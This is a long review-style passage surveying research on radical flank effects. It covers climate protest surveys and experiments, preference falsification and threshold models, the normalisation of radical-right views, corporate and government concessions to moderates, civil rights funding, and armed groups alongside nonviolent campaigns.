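Real groups have histories and enemies, which invented groups lack. To see what happens with real groups, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest, surveyed the public before and after a week of disruption by Just Stop Oil. From 7 to 11 November 2022, the group's activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing gantries over the road. The pollster YouGov interviewed 1,741 people just before the protests and interviewed 1,415 of them again in the fortnight after. The moderate group in the survey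 was Friends of the Earth, a long-established charity that relies on petitions, legal challenges and community organising.

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Average support rose from 4.35 to 4.41 on a 7-point scale, and identification with its activists from 3.98 to 4.06. These changes are small, although the researchers calculate that 2.6 percentage points equals 1.75 million people.

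The same people were interviewed twice, so the rise cannot come from a different mix of people in the second survey. This doesn't show that Just Stop Oil caused the rise, because other things happened in the same fortnight. The most obvious was COP27, the annual United Nations climate conference, which ran from 6 to 18 November and got plenty of news coverage. A control group would need people who had followed the same news but heard nothing about the M25, and there was no such group to interview because the story was national.

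Social Change Lab therefore compared respondents. Those who reported greater awareness of Just Stop Oil in the second survey than in the first also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. The link was statistically significant but weak. Each extra point on the 4-point awareness scale went with a 0.09 rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness rose by about 0.2 points on average. If those are scale points and the link is causal, the protests would account for a rise in support of about 0.02, roughly a third of the total rise.

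Following the news more closely could produce the same link. Someone who read a lot of climate news that fortnight would have learned about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth because of COP27. The researchers reply that coverage of the conference should also have increased support for climate policies, yet people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil showed no such increase. This is a reasonable argument against COP27 as the whole explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that some people had become more interested in campaign groups.

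The awareness question also has problems. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* shows that interviewees saw a short description and photographs of both organisations immediately before saying how much they had heard about them. Some may therefore have remembered in the second survey what they had learned about Just Stop Oil from the first. Social Change Lab concedes that presenting the two groups together could also have sharpened the contrast between them.

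After the protests, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87 per cent before. When a reader questioned the figure, Social Change Lab replied that it was probably too high, since about 60 per cent had said they knew of an organisation that did not exist. The reader worried that people who like to seem well informed about the environment may also like to say they support Friends of the Earth. Comparing each person's two interviews removes the effect of that habit if the habit stays the same, but not if taking the first survey made someone keener to appear knowledgeable in the second.

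The other outcomes were less favourable to the protesters. Average support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 between the surveys, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did not appear to be the cause. People whose awareness had grown became slightly less supportive, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Greater awareness also did not make people more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events. Social Change Lab had found people more willing to act after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, and suggests the public may have seen the depots as more legitimate targets than a motorway.

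The researchers also saw signs of polarisation. Among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil were less supportive of climate policies. Among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil were more supportive. This pattern is clear in comparisons between different people, but it may have existed long before the M25 protests, since opponents of climate policy have their own reasons to follow Just Stop Oil in the news. The changes between the two surveys fit the same pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance (p = 0.14).

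The survey measured opinion on ending exploration for new oil, refusing new drilling licences and paying for home insulation, none of which is an extreme demand. These policies were treated in the questionnaire as in line with the demands of both organisations, and Just Stop Oil was considered the radical group because it stopped traffic.

Social Change Lab's researchers published the survey in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 with Brent Simpson, who also worked on the 2022 experiments, as a co-author. The survey and the experiments are therefore less independent of each other than they first appear, though his involvement doesn't weaken the data.

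### Larger samples and longer periods

The largest of the newer experiments on tactics found that extreme protests did not raise support for a moderate climate group. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, Fuller and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. Some read about a climate protest, which could be a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, while a control group read about no protest. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the group behind it and the less willing they were to join the climate movement. The sample was nearly five times as large as the one in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, so a gain in support for the moderate group of the size they reported would probably have shown up.

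In the French experiment, extreme protests also lowered support for climate policies themselves, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, an effect Simpson and colleagues had not found. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller experiments by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 psychology students in Australia and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The radical protests turned people against the activists, but Nylund and colleagues found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement or its cause. Experiments with a few hundred people can easily miss a modest drop in support, so the French result deserves more weight, though the difference between countries may also matter.

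What the moderates say about the radicals could explain some of the disagreement. In the Austrian experiment *They're going too far*, with 1,407 adults, a radical group increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it, and not when they endorsed its actions. People saw the moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more, the same sequence Simpson and colleagues proposed. This also fits the idea that contrast depends on people seeing the two groups as separate. The moderates in the 2022 experiments had said nothing about the radicals, so silence may sometimes be enough. Moderates can also reject the radicals' tactics without rejecting their complaint. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, discussing a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, advises radical and moderate groups to stress the grievances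 they share.

All of these experiments measure first reactions, but in real life people hear about the same groups for months or years, and their annoyance may fade or harden. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, tried to follow this process in Germany. They chose Fridays for Future, which grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strikes and mostly held authorised marches, as the moderate group. The radical group was Last Generation, whose members blocked roads and vandalised buildings and artworks from January 2022. The researchers collected 2,376 articles from eight German news outlets and 225,121 readers' comments, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to rate how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of human readers.

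Last Generation and Fridays for Future were in the news at the same time, so a rise in support for Fridays for Future after a road blockade is weak evidence that the blockade caused it. Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore compared how support for Fridays for Future changed after coverage of each group. They analysed comments from only two outlets, the left-leaning *Zeit* and the right-leaning *Welt*, because these had supplied nearly all the comments on Fridays for Future.

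Readers of the two newspapers reacted in opposite ways. For every ten more articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7 per cent on *Zeit* and fell by 5 per cent on *Welt*. Ten more articles about Fridays for Future lowered the odds by 10 per cent on *Zeit* and raised them by 4 per cent on *Welt*. The radicals therefore helped the moderates among sympathetic readers and hurt them among unsympathetic ones. Dasch and colleagues' American experiment found a similar pattern of sympathy, except that unsympathetic participants were unmoved rather than more hostile. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

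The news articles seem to show a relative benefit for Fridays for Future at both ends of the political spectrum. For every ten additional articles in the previous month, the odds of favourable coverage of Fridays for Future were 20 per cent higher if those articles were about Last Generation than if they were about Fridays for Future. Coverage stayed level after stories about Last Generation and became less favourable after repeated stories about Fridays for Future, perhaps because journalists were tired of the subject. This is a gain for the moderates only if, without Last Generation, the papers would have filled the space with more stories about Fridays for Future.

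The short-term benefit did not last. The trend of opinion about Fridays for Future did not reliably change after Last Generation arrived, in either articles or comments. From August 2018 to October 2023, comments on *Zeit* became more favourable to Fridays for Future as coverage of climate protest accumulated, but the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 14 per cent for every 100 articles about Fridays for Future and only 7 per cent for every 100 about Last Generation. On *Welt*, comments grew more hostile as coverage of either group accumulated. People who comment on news sites are a small and unusually opinionated part of the public, and Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that some of the comments may have come from coordinated or automated accounts.

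## How an unusual demand becomes acceptable to say aloud

A shopkeeper in a farming town may want a ban on cages for hens but never mention it, because she assumes her customers would think her a crank. Some of them may be keeping quiet for the same reason. If someone argues for a ban at a public meeting and still has their friends a month later, the rest learn that they can say it too. Open support for a ban then jumps, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

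Contrast and anchoring change what a listener thinks of a demand. This process instead changes her beliefs about how many other people agree with her and how they would treat her if she said so.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of how others might react. A related idea from psychology is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a view, wrongly believe that most others accept it, and act as if they accept it too. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites an example of each. American college graduates admit to less support for immigration restrictions when researchers ask directly than when they ask indirectly. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

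People who hide their real opinions mislead others about how common those opinions are, so concealment and misjudged public opinion often occur together. But a person who hides an opinion may be right that hardly anyone shares it. An outspoken radical can bring hidden support for a demand into the open only if some people already support it privately.

### One more speaker

Suppose all ten members of a town council privately favour a ban on factory farming. Each will say so only after a certain number of other people have, and this number is the councillor's threshold. Activists then come to a meeting and call for a ban. The table shows what happens in three such councils.

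| Council | Thresholds of the ten councillors | Councillors who speak up after one activist | Councillors who speak up after two activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 1 |

In council A, the activist's speech is enough to get the councillor whose threshold is 1 to speak. That makes two voices, which is enough for the next councillor, and so on until all ten have spoken. Council B differs in only one person, who needs to hear three voices instead of two, so the chain stops after the first councillor. A second activist restarts it. In council C, a second activist has no effect, and it would take four activists to start the chain.

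An anonymous poll would find unanimous support in all three councils, so it could not predict in which ones members would speak up. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made a similar point about crowds in 1978, arguing that one person's threshold for joining in may decide whether a riot starts. This dependence on one person also makes the mechanism easy to invoke after a campaign succeeds and hard to rule out after one fails, since one more person speaking up might have changed the outcome.

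Some evidence suggests that people start repeating a message once they have seen it from enough different sources. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes an experiment in which automated social media accounts controlled how many sources showed users a hashtag. The results were better explained by users adopting the hashtag after a threshold number of sources than by each exposure having an independent chance of persuading them. Using a hashtag carries little risk, though, and people may need much more encouragement to voice an opinion that could lose them friends.

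The example also assumes that councillors count an activist's voice toward their thresholds. If they discount her because they expect an animal rights activist to make such a demand, all three councils stay silent. If they see the crowd jeer at her, their thresholds may rise, and a rise of one in every threshold would be enough to stop a lone activist from prompting anyone in council A to speak.

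Voicing a radical demand might make it safer for others to voice a milder one. In a computer model of online debate, *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) gives each simulated person a "soft" Overton window, which runs between the most extreme opinions that person remembers others expressing. The model penalizes anyone who expresses a view outside their own window. On the 0 to 10 scale of farm laws used earlier, someone who has never heard an opinion stricter than 4 would be penalized for asking for 5.5. Once she has heard an abolitionist ask for 9, she can ask for 5.5 without penalty. This effect is an assumption built into the model, which treats every speaker alike, whereas experiments with real politicians suggest that who is speaking matters a great deal.

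### Donations in Pittsburgh

Bursztyn and his colleagues designed their main experiment to separate what people think from what they will let others see. Between August and October 2018, they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Hillary Clinton had won the county in the 2016 election, while Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area. The researchers told some participants only about Clinton's win and others only about Trump's. This let them change participants' impressions of local opinion without lying.

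They then offered each participant a dollar for authorising a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants far less immigration. The description of the organisation quoted its founder's view that European-American culture needs a European-American majority to survive. Half of the participants read that the researchers would publish only overall percentages. The other half read that their individual decisions would go on a website for all the Pittsburgh participants, with a hint that their names might appear too. (In fact they did not.)

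| | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Donated when the decision was private | 30% | 31% |
| Donated when the decision seemed public | 20% | 33% |

People who heard about Clinton's victory were less willing to donate if others might find out, but people who heard about Trump's were not. Private donations were almost identical in both groups, so the news seems to have made people who were already hostile to immigrants readier to show it, rather than making anybody more hostile.

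The researchers' explanation can be written as a short formula. Let *V* be what someone gains from acting on a view, *M* the weight she gives to other people's approval, and *P* the share of people she believes hold the same view. She hides the view in public if

*V* < *M*(1 − 2*P*).

If she thinks that 30 per cent of people agree with her, the pressure to hide her view is 0.4*M*. At 45 per cent it is 0.1*M*, and at 50 per cent it is zero. Above that, the pressure falls on people who hold the opposite view. Participants who heard about Clinton guessed on average that 42.6 per cent of Pittsburgh voters agreed with the founder's statement, while those who heard about Trump guessed 50.1 per cent. With these averages, the formula gives a pressure of about 0.15*M* for the first group and none for the second. This matches the donations, but the calculation is rough because agreeing with one statement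 is not the same as supporting the organisation.

The participants guessed after deciding whether to donate, and some may have raised their guesses to justify a donation. The comparison also can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment, run around the time of the election, supports the first explanation. In the weeks before the vote, people were less likely to donate if they expected a surveyor to see their decision, but in the week after it they were not.

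Bursztyn and colleagues also tested how people treat someone who has voiced an unpopular view. They gave 1,830 Democrats two dollars each to share with an earlier participant who had made the anti-immigration donation. Those who had donated publicly in an area Trump won received 88 cents on average, while all other donors received between 78 and 81. Eight per cent of the Democrats paired with these public donors gave nothing, compared with about 20 per cent of those paired with other donors.

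The Democrats could assume that someone who donated publicly in a Trump area was going along with the neighbours. They didn't make this allowance for people who had donated privately in the same kind of area, so they were probably excusing the donor rather than the opinion. Still, a view that seems common becomes less socially risky to express, even in front of people who dislike it, and that should lower other people's thresholds for speaking.

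### Parties that just get into parliament

In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (2021), the political scientist Vicente Valentim found a similar change outside the laboratory. People vote in secret, but an interviewer hears their answers, so he divided the share of post-election survey respondents who said they had voted for a radical-right party by the party's official vote share. A party with 5 per cent of the official vote and 4 per cent in the survey would score 0.8, about the average for these parties. Voters for other kinds of party did not hide their choice in this way.

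Many countries have a legal threshold for entering parliament, such as 5 per cent of the vote in Germany and 4 per cent in Sweden. Valentim compared radical-right parties that narrowly cleared the threshold with ones that narrowly missed it, using 80 results from 58 elections in 21 countries. For every ten people who had voted for one of these parties, four or five more admitted it when the party narrowly cleared the threshold than when it narrowly missed. Centre-right parties showed no such jump, which counts against the idea that people simply like to say they backed a winner.

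Eighty results is a small sample for this method, which relies mostly on those close to a threshold, so the true jump could be much smaller. Valentim also followed the UK Independence Party, which contested several elections before it won a seat in the House of Commons in 2015. After that, the share of its voters who admitted their choice rose by about 20 percentage points relative to the main British parties. His third comparison used surveys that questioned some people in person or by telephone and others by post or online. People said they liked a party less when speaking to an interviewer, but this gap was smaller for parties in parliament, and it shrank most for the radical right.

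As in Pittsburgh, the change was in what people would admit, since Valentim's measure starts from votes they had already cast. But the signal here seems to have been the party's presence in parliament, not its popularity. A party with 5.1 per cent of the vote is hardly more popular than one with 4.9 per cent, but only the first has seats. Valentim also found larger effects among people interviewed longer after the election, which suggests that they were responding to seeing the party in parliament, not to the result on election night.

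### Whether private opinion follows

In a later book, *The normalization of the radical right* (2024), Valentim argues that radical-right behaviour has increased in Western democracies but the number of people with radical-right views has not. More people will hear a view once others can express it freely, and some may come to share it, but in his account this does not explain the increase.

*Changes in Americans' prejudices during the presidency of Donald Trump* (2022) draws on 13 studies with more than 10,000 participants and reports that racial and religious prejudice rose among Trump's supporters and fell among his opponents. Averaging the two groups would have hidden much of the change. *Once they are seated* summarizes mixed findings from Europe, where some researchers have found that voters move further apart after a radical-right party enters parliament, while others have found no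 effect on opposition to immigration.

After the 2016 election, psychologists found that Americans thought it more acceptable to express prejudice against the groups Trump had attacked in his campaign, yet both his voters and Clinton's reported less prejudice of their own. Arnold and colleagues repeated the work around the 2024 election in *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026). They asked about 128 groups, with 362 participants before the vote and 261 after it. Most ratings hardly changed. For the groups Trump had spoken of most negatively, however, perceived acceptability rose again, and this time participants also reported more prejudice of their own.

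PsyPost's *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice* notes that the participants in 2024 were undergraduates. The study also had no comparison group that had missed the election. Students may have admitted more prejudice to the researchers in 2024 because they felt freer to do so, since people misrepresent their views in surveys about their own prejudice.

### Who is speaking

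A small campaigning group doesn't poll the whole electorate, as an election does, or make its members more respectable, as a parliament does. Someone who hears abolitionists call for an end to animal farming may therefore learn only that abolitionists want it, which she already knew.

In *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025) tested how much the speaker matters. People in Germany read similar anti-immigration statements from politicians in either the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) or the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The CDU statements did more to weaken the norm of tolerance. PoliticsHome reports that the AfD statements had no effect on that norm.

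The lack of effect seems to hide two reactions. Statements from the CDU made right-wing participants think the norm was weaker, while statements from the AfD provoked a backlash among left-wing participants that the CDU's did not. Valentim and colleagues suggest that this is because mainstream politicians represent more people or have higher status. These differences come from splitting the sample, so they are less certain than the main result, but other work also suggests that mainstream speakers can shift norms. Karcic's *How Mainstream Accommodation of Far-Right Rhetoric Weakens Anti-Prejudice Norms* reports two experiments, with 7,200 people in total, in which prejudiced statements by mainstream parties weakened the norm considerably in Germany and less in Denmark.

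Publicity for a fringe group may make it look bigger without making it look more acceptable. Selvanathan, Leidner and colleagues (2025), in *Far-right movements in the Western world*, surveyed 2,576 people in 15 countries, concentrating on those who did not share the far right's ideology. People who had seen more coverage of the far right thought it more widespread, but not consistently more accepted. Overall, their answers suggested alarm more than growing tolerance. The coverage may not have caused the alarm, since people who already fear the far right may follow news about it more closely. But in an earlier experiment, two of the researchers found that Americans warmed to the alt-right, a white nationalist movement, when they believed it was gaining acceptance, but not when they believed it was growing.

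Nearly all of this evidence concerns hostility to immigrants and minorities, where speakers break a norm that many people think is right. A call to end animal farming may strike people as odd or annoying without seeming shameful, so both the stigma and the backlash could be weaker. None of these researchers tested whether hearing such a call makes people think a cage ban has more supporters. The survey experiments in which extreme proposals made milder policies look more centrist come closer, but they tested where a policy seems to lie on the political spectrum, not whether people can support it in front of others. Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment hinted that violence made the moderates seem more popular, but that result doesn't show whether the radicals' own demand became more acceptable.

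Advocates can try to make up for their low standing by recruiting respected allies, as the organisers of open letters on AI have done with scientists. They can also tell people what others think. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed 2,688 Americans videos that corrected mistaken beliefs about what others thought and did about climate change, explained a carbon tax, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, but the increase faded within months. One video is a small part of what people hear about taxes, so a campaign would presumably have to repeat the message.

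### Do politicians lead or follow?

Overton's colleagues held that politicians mostly follow changes in public opinion. If so, a mainstream politician who takes up a fringe demand may only be responding to a change that has already happened. *Norms of Democracy, Staged Democrats, and Supply of Exclusionary Ideology* (2024), Valentim's study of more than 300 Swiss referendums over 38 years, found evidence that politicians follow the public in this way. The gap between how people voted and what they told surveys was three times as large when a far-right party had endorsed one of the positions. When the votes exposed more of this hidden support, far-right parties made fewer positive references to minorities at the next election. They seem to have learned that they could take more extreme positions than they had thought.

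Mueller (2025), in *Normalizing the Normalization of the Far Right*, argues the opposite, that voters take their cues from politicians. His example is the CDU's decision to rely on AfD votes to pass a motion in the German parliament a few weeks before the February 2025 election. He also thinks that normalisation is almost impossible to reverse. *Re-stigmatizing the radical right*, an experiment in Spain, seems to support this, since attempts to restore the stigma failed and in some cases backfired. But the researchers used only short texts, which may be too weak to restore the stigma of a party that has spent years in parliament.

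The German experiments support Mueller on one point, because the researchers randomly assigned which politician's words people read, and those words changed what people believed about the norm. The Swiss referendums show influence in the other direction, from voters to politicians. Both can happen in turn. A vote reveals hidden support, politicians grow bolder, and other people conclude from their boldness that the view is respectable. A radical group could start this process by forcing a vote, but if most people had been silent because they disagreed, the vote would reveal how little hidden support there was.

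## Why authorities may concede to moderates when radicals press them

A company or government can give in to campaigners without agreeing with them. If refusing becomes damaging enough, it may look for a group it finds acceptable and settle with them, even though no customer or voter has changed their mind. Chenoweth and Schock cite histories of the American labour movement in which collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist organisations had mobilised workers in the early twentieth century.

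### What a deal has to achieve

Suppose a reform would cost a company $4 million, while ignoring the moderate group that wants it would cost $2 million in bad publicity. The company refuses. Then a radical group starts blockading its warehouses, which adds $5 million to the cost of refusing. The company's decision now depends on what it expects the radicals to do after a deal with the moderates.

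| Situation | Cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No radicals | 2 | 4 | Refuses |
| A deal cuts radical pressure from 5 to 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Concedes |
| The radicals carry on regardless | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Refuses |

In the last row, the company would pay for the reform and still have blockaded warehouses. A deal is worth making only if it removes more than 2 units of pressure, because the reform costs 2 more than ignoring the moderates did. The total pressure doesn't matter by itself. If it doubled to 10 and a deal didn't reduce it, refusing would cost 12 and conceding 14, so the company would still refuse.

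Like blockades, a peaceful group's demand for a total ban can make refusal more expensive, if the company thinks legislators might listen. A 10 per cent chance of a ban that would cost the company 50 has an expected cost of 5. If accepting the milder reform cuts that chance to 2 per cent, the expected cost falls to 1, and the company concedes, as in the second row. A ban that no legislator would consider adds nothing to the cost of refusing, so this mechanism works only if the extreme demand is credible, which contrast may not require.

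Baron, Neale and Rao (2016), in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, had people play out this kind of bargaining online. Two advertising firms competed to work with a cooperative privacy group, which could take only one partner. The chosen firm received an endorsement worth $20 and avoided a confrontational group's hacking campaign, which was certain to hit the other firm. If the attack would cost $30, the partnership was worth $50, so in theory each firm should have offered to give up $50 of revenue to protect privacy. If the attack would cost $52, each should have offered $72. Actual offers were $8 to $14 lower, but they rose with the cost of the attack.

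The researchers had partly guaranteed that result by excluding anyone who lowered an offer as the threat grew, reasoning that these people had probably misunderstood the game. The rules also guaranteed that a deal would end the threat, which a real company can't count on.

People playing the cooperative group could give some of their money to the confrontational one. A gift of $10 increased the threatened harm by $15 and should have increased the firms' offers by the same amount, yet 32 per cent gave nothing. Baron and colleagues conclude that these players hadn't noticed how much they gained from the confrontational group's threats.

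### Gupta's game

In a 2002 conference paper on nationalist movements, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled the choices facing moderates and their target as a game. The moderates first decide whether to distance themselves clearly from the radicals, and the target then decides whether to concede. If it refuses, the result depends on whether it is strong enough to defeat the movement.

| | Target concedes | Strong target refuses | Weak target refuses |
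|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates distance themselves | Moderates gain, radicals lose | Both lose | Radicals gain, moderates lose |
| Moderates do not distance themselves | Both gain | Both lose | Both gain |

The game has four possible outcomes: both groups gain, both lose, or either one gains at the other's expense. Gupta uses "positive radical flank effect" more narrowly than Haines, only for when the moderates gain and the radicals lose.

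Moderates who keep their distance from radicals let the target reward them without rewarding the radicals. A weak target has good reason to settle with these moderates, because if it refuses, the radicals take over the movement. A strong target can defeat both groups, so it will concede only if the fight would hurt it more than the reform. Keeping their distance is also risky for moderates, because a weak target may refuse anyway. The radicals would then gain and the moderates would lose, whereas both would have gained if the moderates had not separated themselves.

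A study of the Texas women's movement by Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch suggests that moderates can benefit from distancing themselves from radicals. According to Chenoweth and Schock, the researchers found that open conflict within the movement let moderates publicly disown the radicals and then appeal to political elites, which helped the moderates achieve their goals.

Moderates who distance themselves from radicals face a difficulty that Gupta's table doesn't show. In the cost example, the company concedes because it expects a deal to reduce the pressure, but moderates who have publicly condemned the radicals can hardly promise that the radicals will stop. A deal can still reduce the pressure if it draws supporters away from radical groups or resolves some of the radicals' grievances.

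### Staples and the Environmental Defense Fund

Thomas Lyon's *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010), a book on environmental groups and business, describes a threat against the office supplies chain Staples. The Rainforest Action Network, an American group that campaigns aggressively against companies, said it would protest unless Staples sold more recycled paper. Staples responded by asking the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

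Staples behaved as the cost argument predicts, but we don't know what it would have done without the threat. Companies also work with the Environmental Defense Fund for its expertise. Walmart began doing so in 2005 to reduce its environmental impact, and Baron and colleagues think it gained useful advice, a better reputation and some protection from other activists. Union-backed groups still kept campaigning against Walmart over its opposition to unions.

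Staples later had a similar experience. It resumed buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia after the supplier pledged to protect forests. Staples brought in Greenpeace to help monitor the pledge, but the Rainforest Action Network still protested at its shops and urged customers to write to its chief executive. Baron and colleagues argue that this pressure made Greenpeace a more attractive partner. They may be right, but a company that expected the protests to continue whatever it did would have had less reason to make a deal. Food companies negotiating with animal welfare groups also face the risk that protests will continue after a deal.

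A company can also draft the compromise itself. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Citigroup for financing projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples. Citigroup eventually joined three other banks in setting up the Equator Principles, standards for the projects they finance. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries followed the principles. The radicals' pressure seems to have produced this concession, and the banks did not need a moderate group to negotiate it with.

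The official who decides must also be free to respond. Grandy and Hiatt examined opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. According to Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest*, this was the first study of radical flanks in regulated markets, which include telecommunications, finance, energy and water. A radical flank hurt the companies where regulators had a lot of discretion over licences, but helped them where regulators had little. Campaigners who copy a tactic from one industry to another may therefore get the opposite result.

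### Money for civil rights organisations

For most of the 1950s, the US Congress could refuse civil rights legislation with few consequences. NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023) describes how segregationist Southern Democrats who chaired Senate committees usually let bills die without a vote. Congress did pass the Civil Rights Act of 1957, but amendments left it largely ineffective. Yet in 1964 and 1965 Congress passed a much stronger Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act and major laws on poverty and schools.

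Haines pointed out that all four laws passed during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual, legal methods. The laws also met long-standing demands of moderate organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), including integrated schools and protection for Black voters. He concluded that officials chose to meet moderate demands over radical ones.

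The timing only partly supports this. Morgan notes that Haines named the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers among the groups whose growing appeal made moderates more acceptable. But activists founded the Black Panther Party in October 1966, after all four laws had passed, and the Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. Neither event could have pushed Congress to act, though earlier unrest may have.

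Haines's main evidence was the outside income of seven organisations, which included government money as well as gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. He ranked the organisations from most moderate to most radical:

1. the National Urban League
2. the NAACP
3. the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund
4. the Southern Regional Council
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference
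6. the Congress of Racial Equality
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee

The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew greatly in the 1960s. The income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines took these trends as evidence that the radicals had helped the moderates instead of provoking a backlash among donors.

Morgan points out that 46 per cent of the outside income in Haines's data was estimated or missing. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality had refused to release complete financial records. Haines had thorough records for moderate groups such as the NAACP, so the gaps weaken his comparison between moderates and radicals more than his finding that moderates received more money. He also had no income data for the Black Muslims or the Panthers, the groups that were supposed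 to have frightened donors.

Even perfect financial records would not show why donors gave more. The moderates' income was already rising in 1957, three years before students founded the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, so something else caused at least part of the increase. The causes of the Ford Foundation's giving are also hard to separate. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 per cent of the foundation's domestic programme spending in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970. Those were years of riots and Black Power, but the foundation also had new leaders, and its staff were pressing for more support for racial justice. The new leaders may have been reacting to the riots.

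The donations also do not show which mechanism was at work, because contrast and bargaining both predict that moderates will receive more money. Donors who feared disorder might have given money to strengthen the leaders they preferred to deal with, or they might have thought the NAACP looked sensible beside the militants.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

People can find a single movement to support almost any view of radicals, so researchers have also compared many movements. William Gamson studied 53 groups that challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when a more militant one was pursuing the same interests.

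Chenoweth and Schock looked for a similar pattern among 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns around the world from 1900 to 2006. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed group alongside them, 22 succeeded (46 per cent), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as democracy, population and state strength.

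In the simple comparison, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a success rate 33 percentage points lower with armed groups to one 4 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with armed groups doing serious harm, but not with a large average benefit. Campaigns did worst when the armed group came from inside the movement, succeeding in 12 of 29 cases, although this difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.094).

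Campaigns with armed groups were also smaller. After adjusting for population, Chenoweth and Schock put their average size at about 50,000 participants, compared with 100,000 for campaigns without armed groups. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so armed groups could indirectly lower a campaign's chance of success if they frighten people away.

Armed groups can also make repression less damaging to the government that uses it. Suppose that in the earlier example the target is a government, which can end all the pressure with a crackdown. If everyone is peaceful, a crackdown does the government 6 units of harm through lost legitimacy, so it prefers a deal that does 5. If some protesters are armed and the public accepts harsher measures, the harm from a crackdown falls to 3, and the government no longer needs a deal.

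When riots broke out during a peaceful campaign against the apartheid laws in 1952, South Africa's government used them to justify mass repression and new limits on meetings. The African National Congress set up an armed wing in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the state had imprisoned the wing's commanders and nearly destroyed it.

The Philippines is a more favourable example. A communist insurgency was spreading in the countryside when a peaceful movement rose against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos in 1983. Chenoweth and Schock think the communists made the peaceful opposition more acceptable to the Filipino elite and to the United States, which eventually abandoned Marcos. Both movements opposed him, but his backers decided that supporting him had become worse than supporting the moderates. Even so, Chenoweth and Schock conclude that the communists had no net effect, because Marcos also used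 them to justify repression. They attribute the crisis that removed him mainly to millions of unarmed protesters.

### When moderates can prevent escalation

An average over many campaigns combines cases where a deal would have reduced the pressure with cases where it would not. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, tried to separate them. They reasoned that governments fear terrorism by a fringe group partly because it may grow into a civil war. A government should therefore be more willing to concede to peaceful leaders who can keep their followers from joining the fringe. Leaders can do this more easily in a movement with a central leadership and a clear chain of command.

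Belgioioso and colleagues tested this on 307 yearly observations of mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. They counted a year as having systematic terrorism if groups with the same broad goals as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46 per cent of the years with terrorism and 36 per cent of the years without it. Central leadership alone made less difference (40 per cent with it, 37 per cent without). But after controlling for campaign size, repression and other factors, they found that campaigns with both terrorism and central leadership were much more likely to make gains. They found no such pattern for riots, which they consider too disorganised to threaten a wider war.

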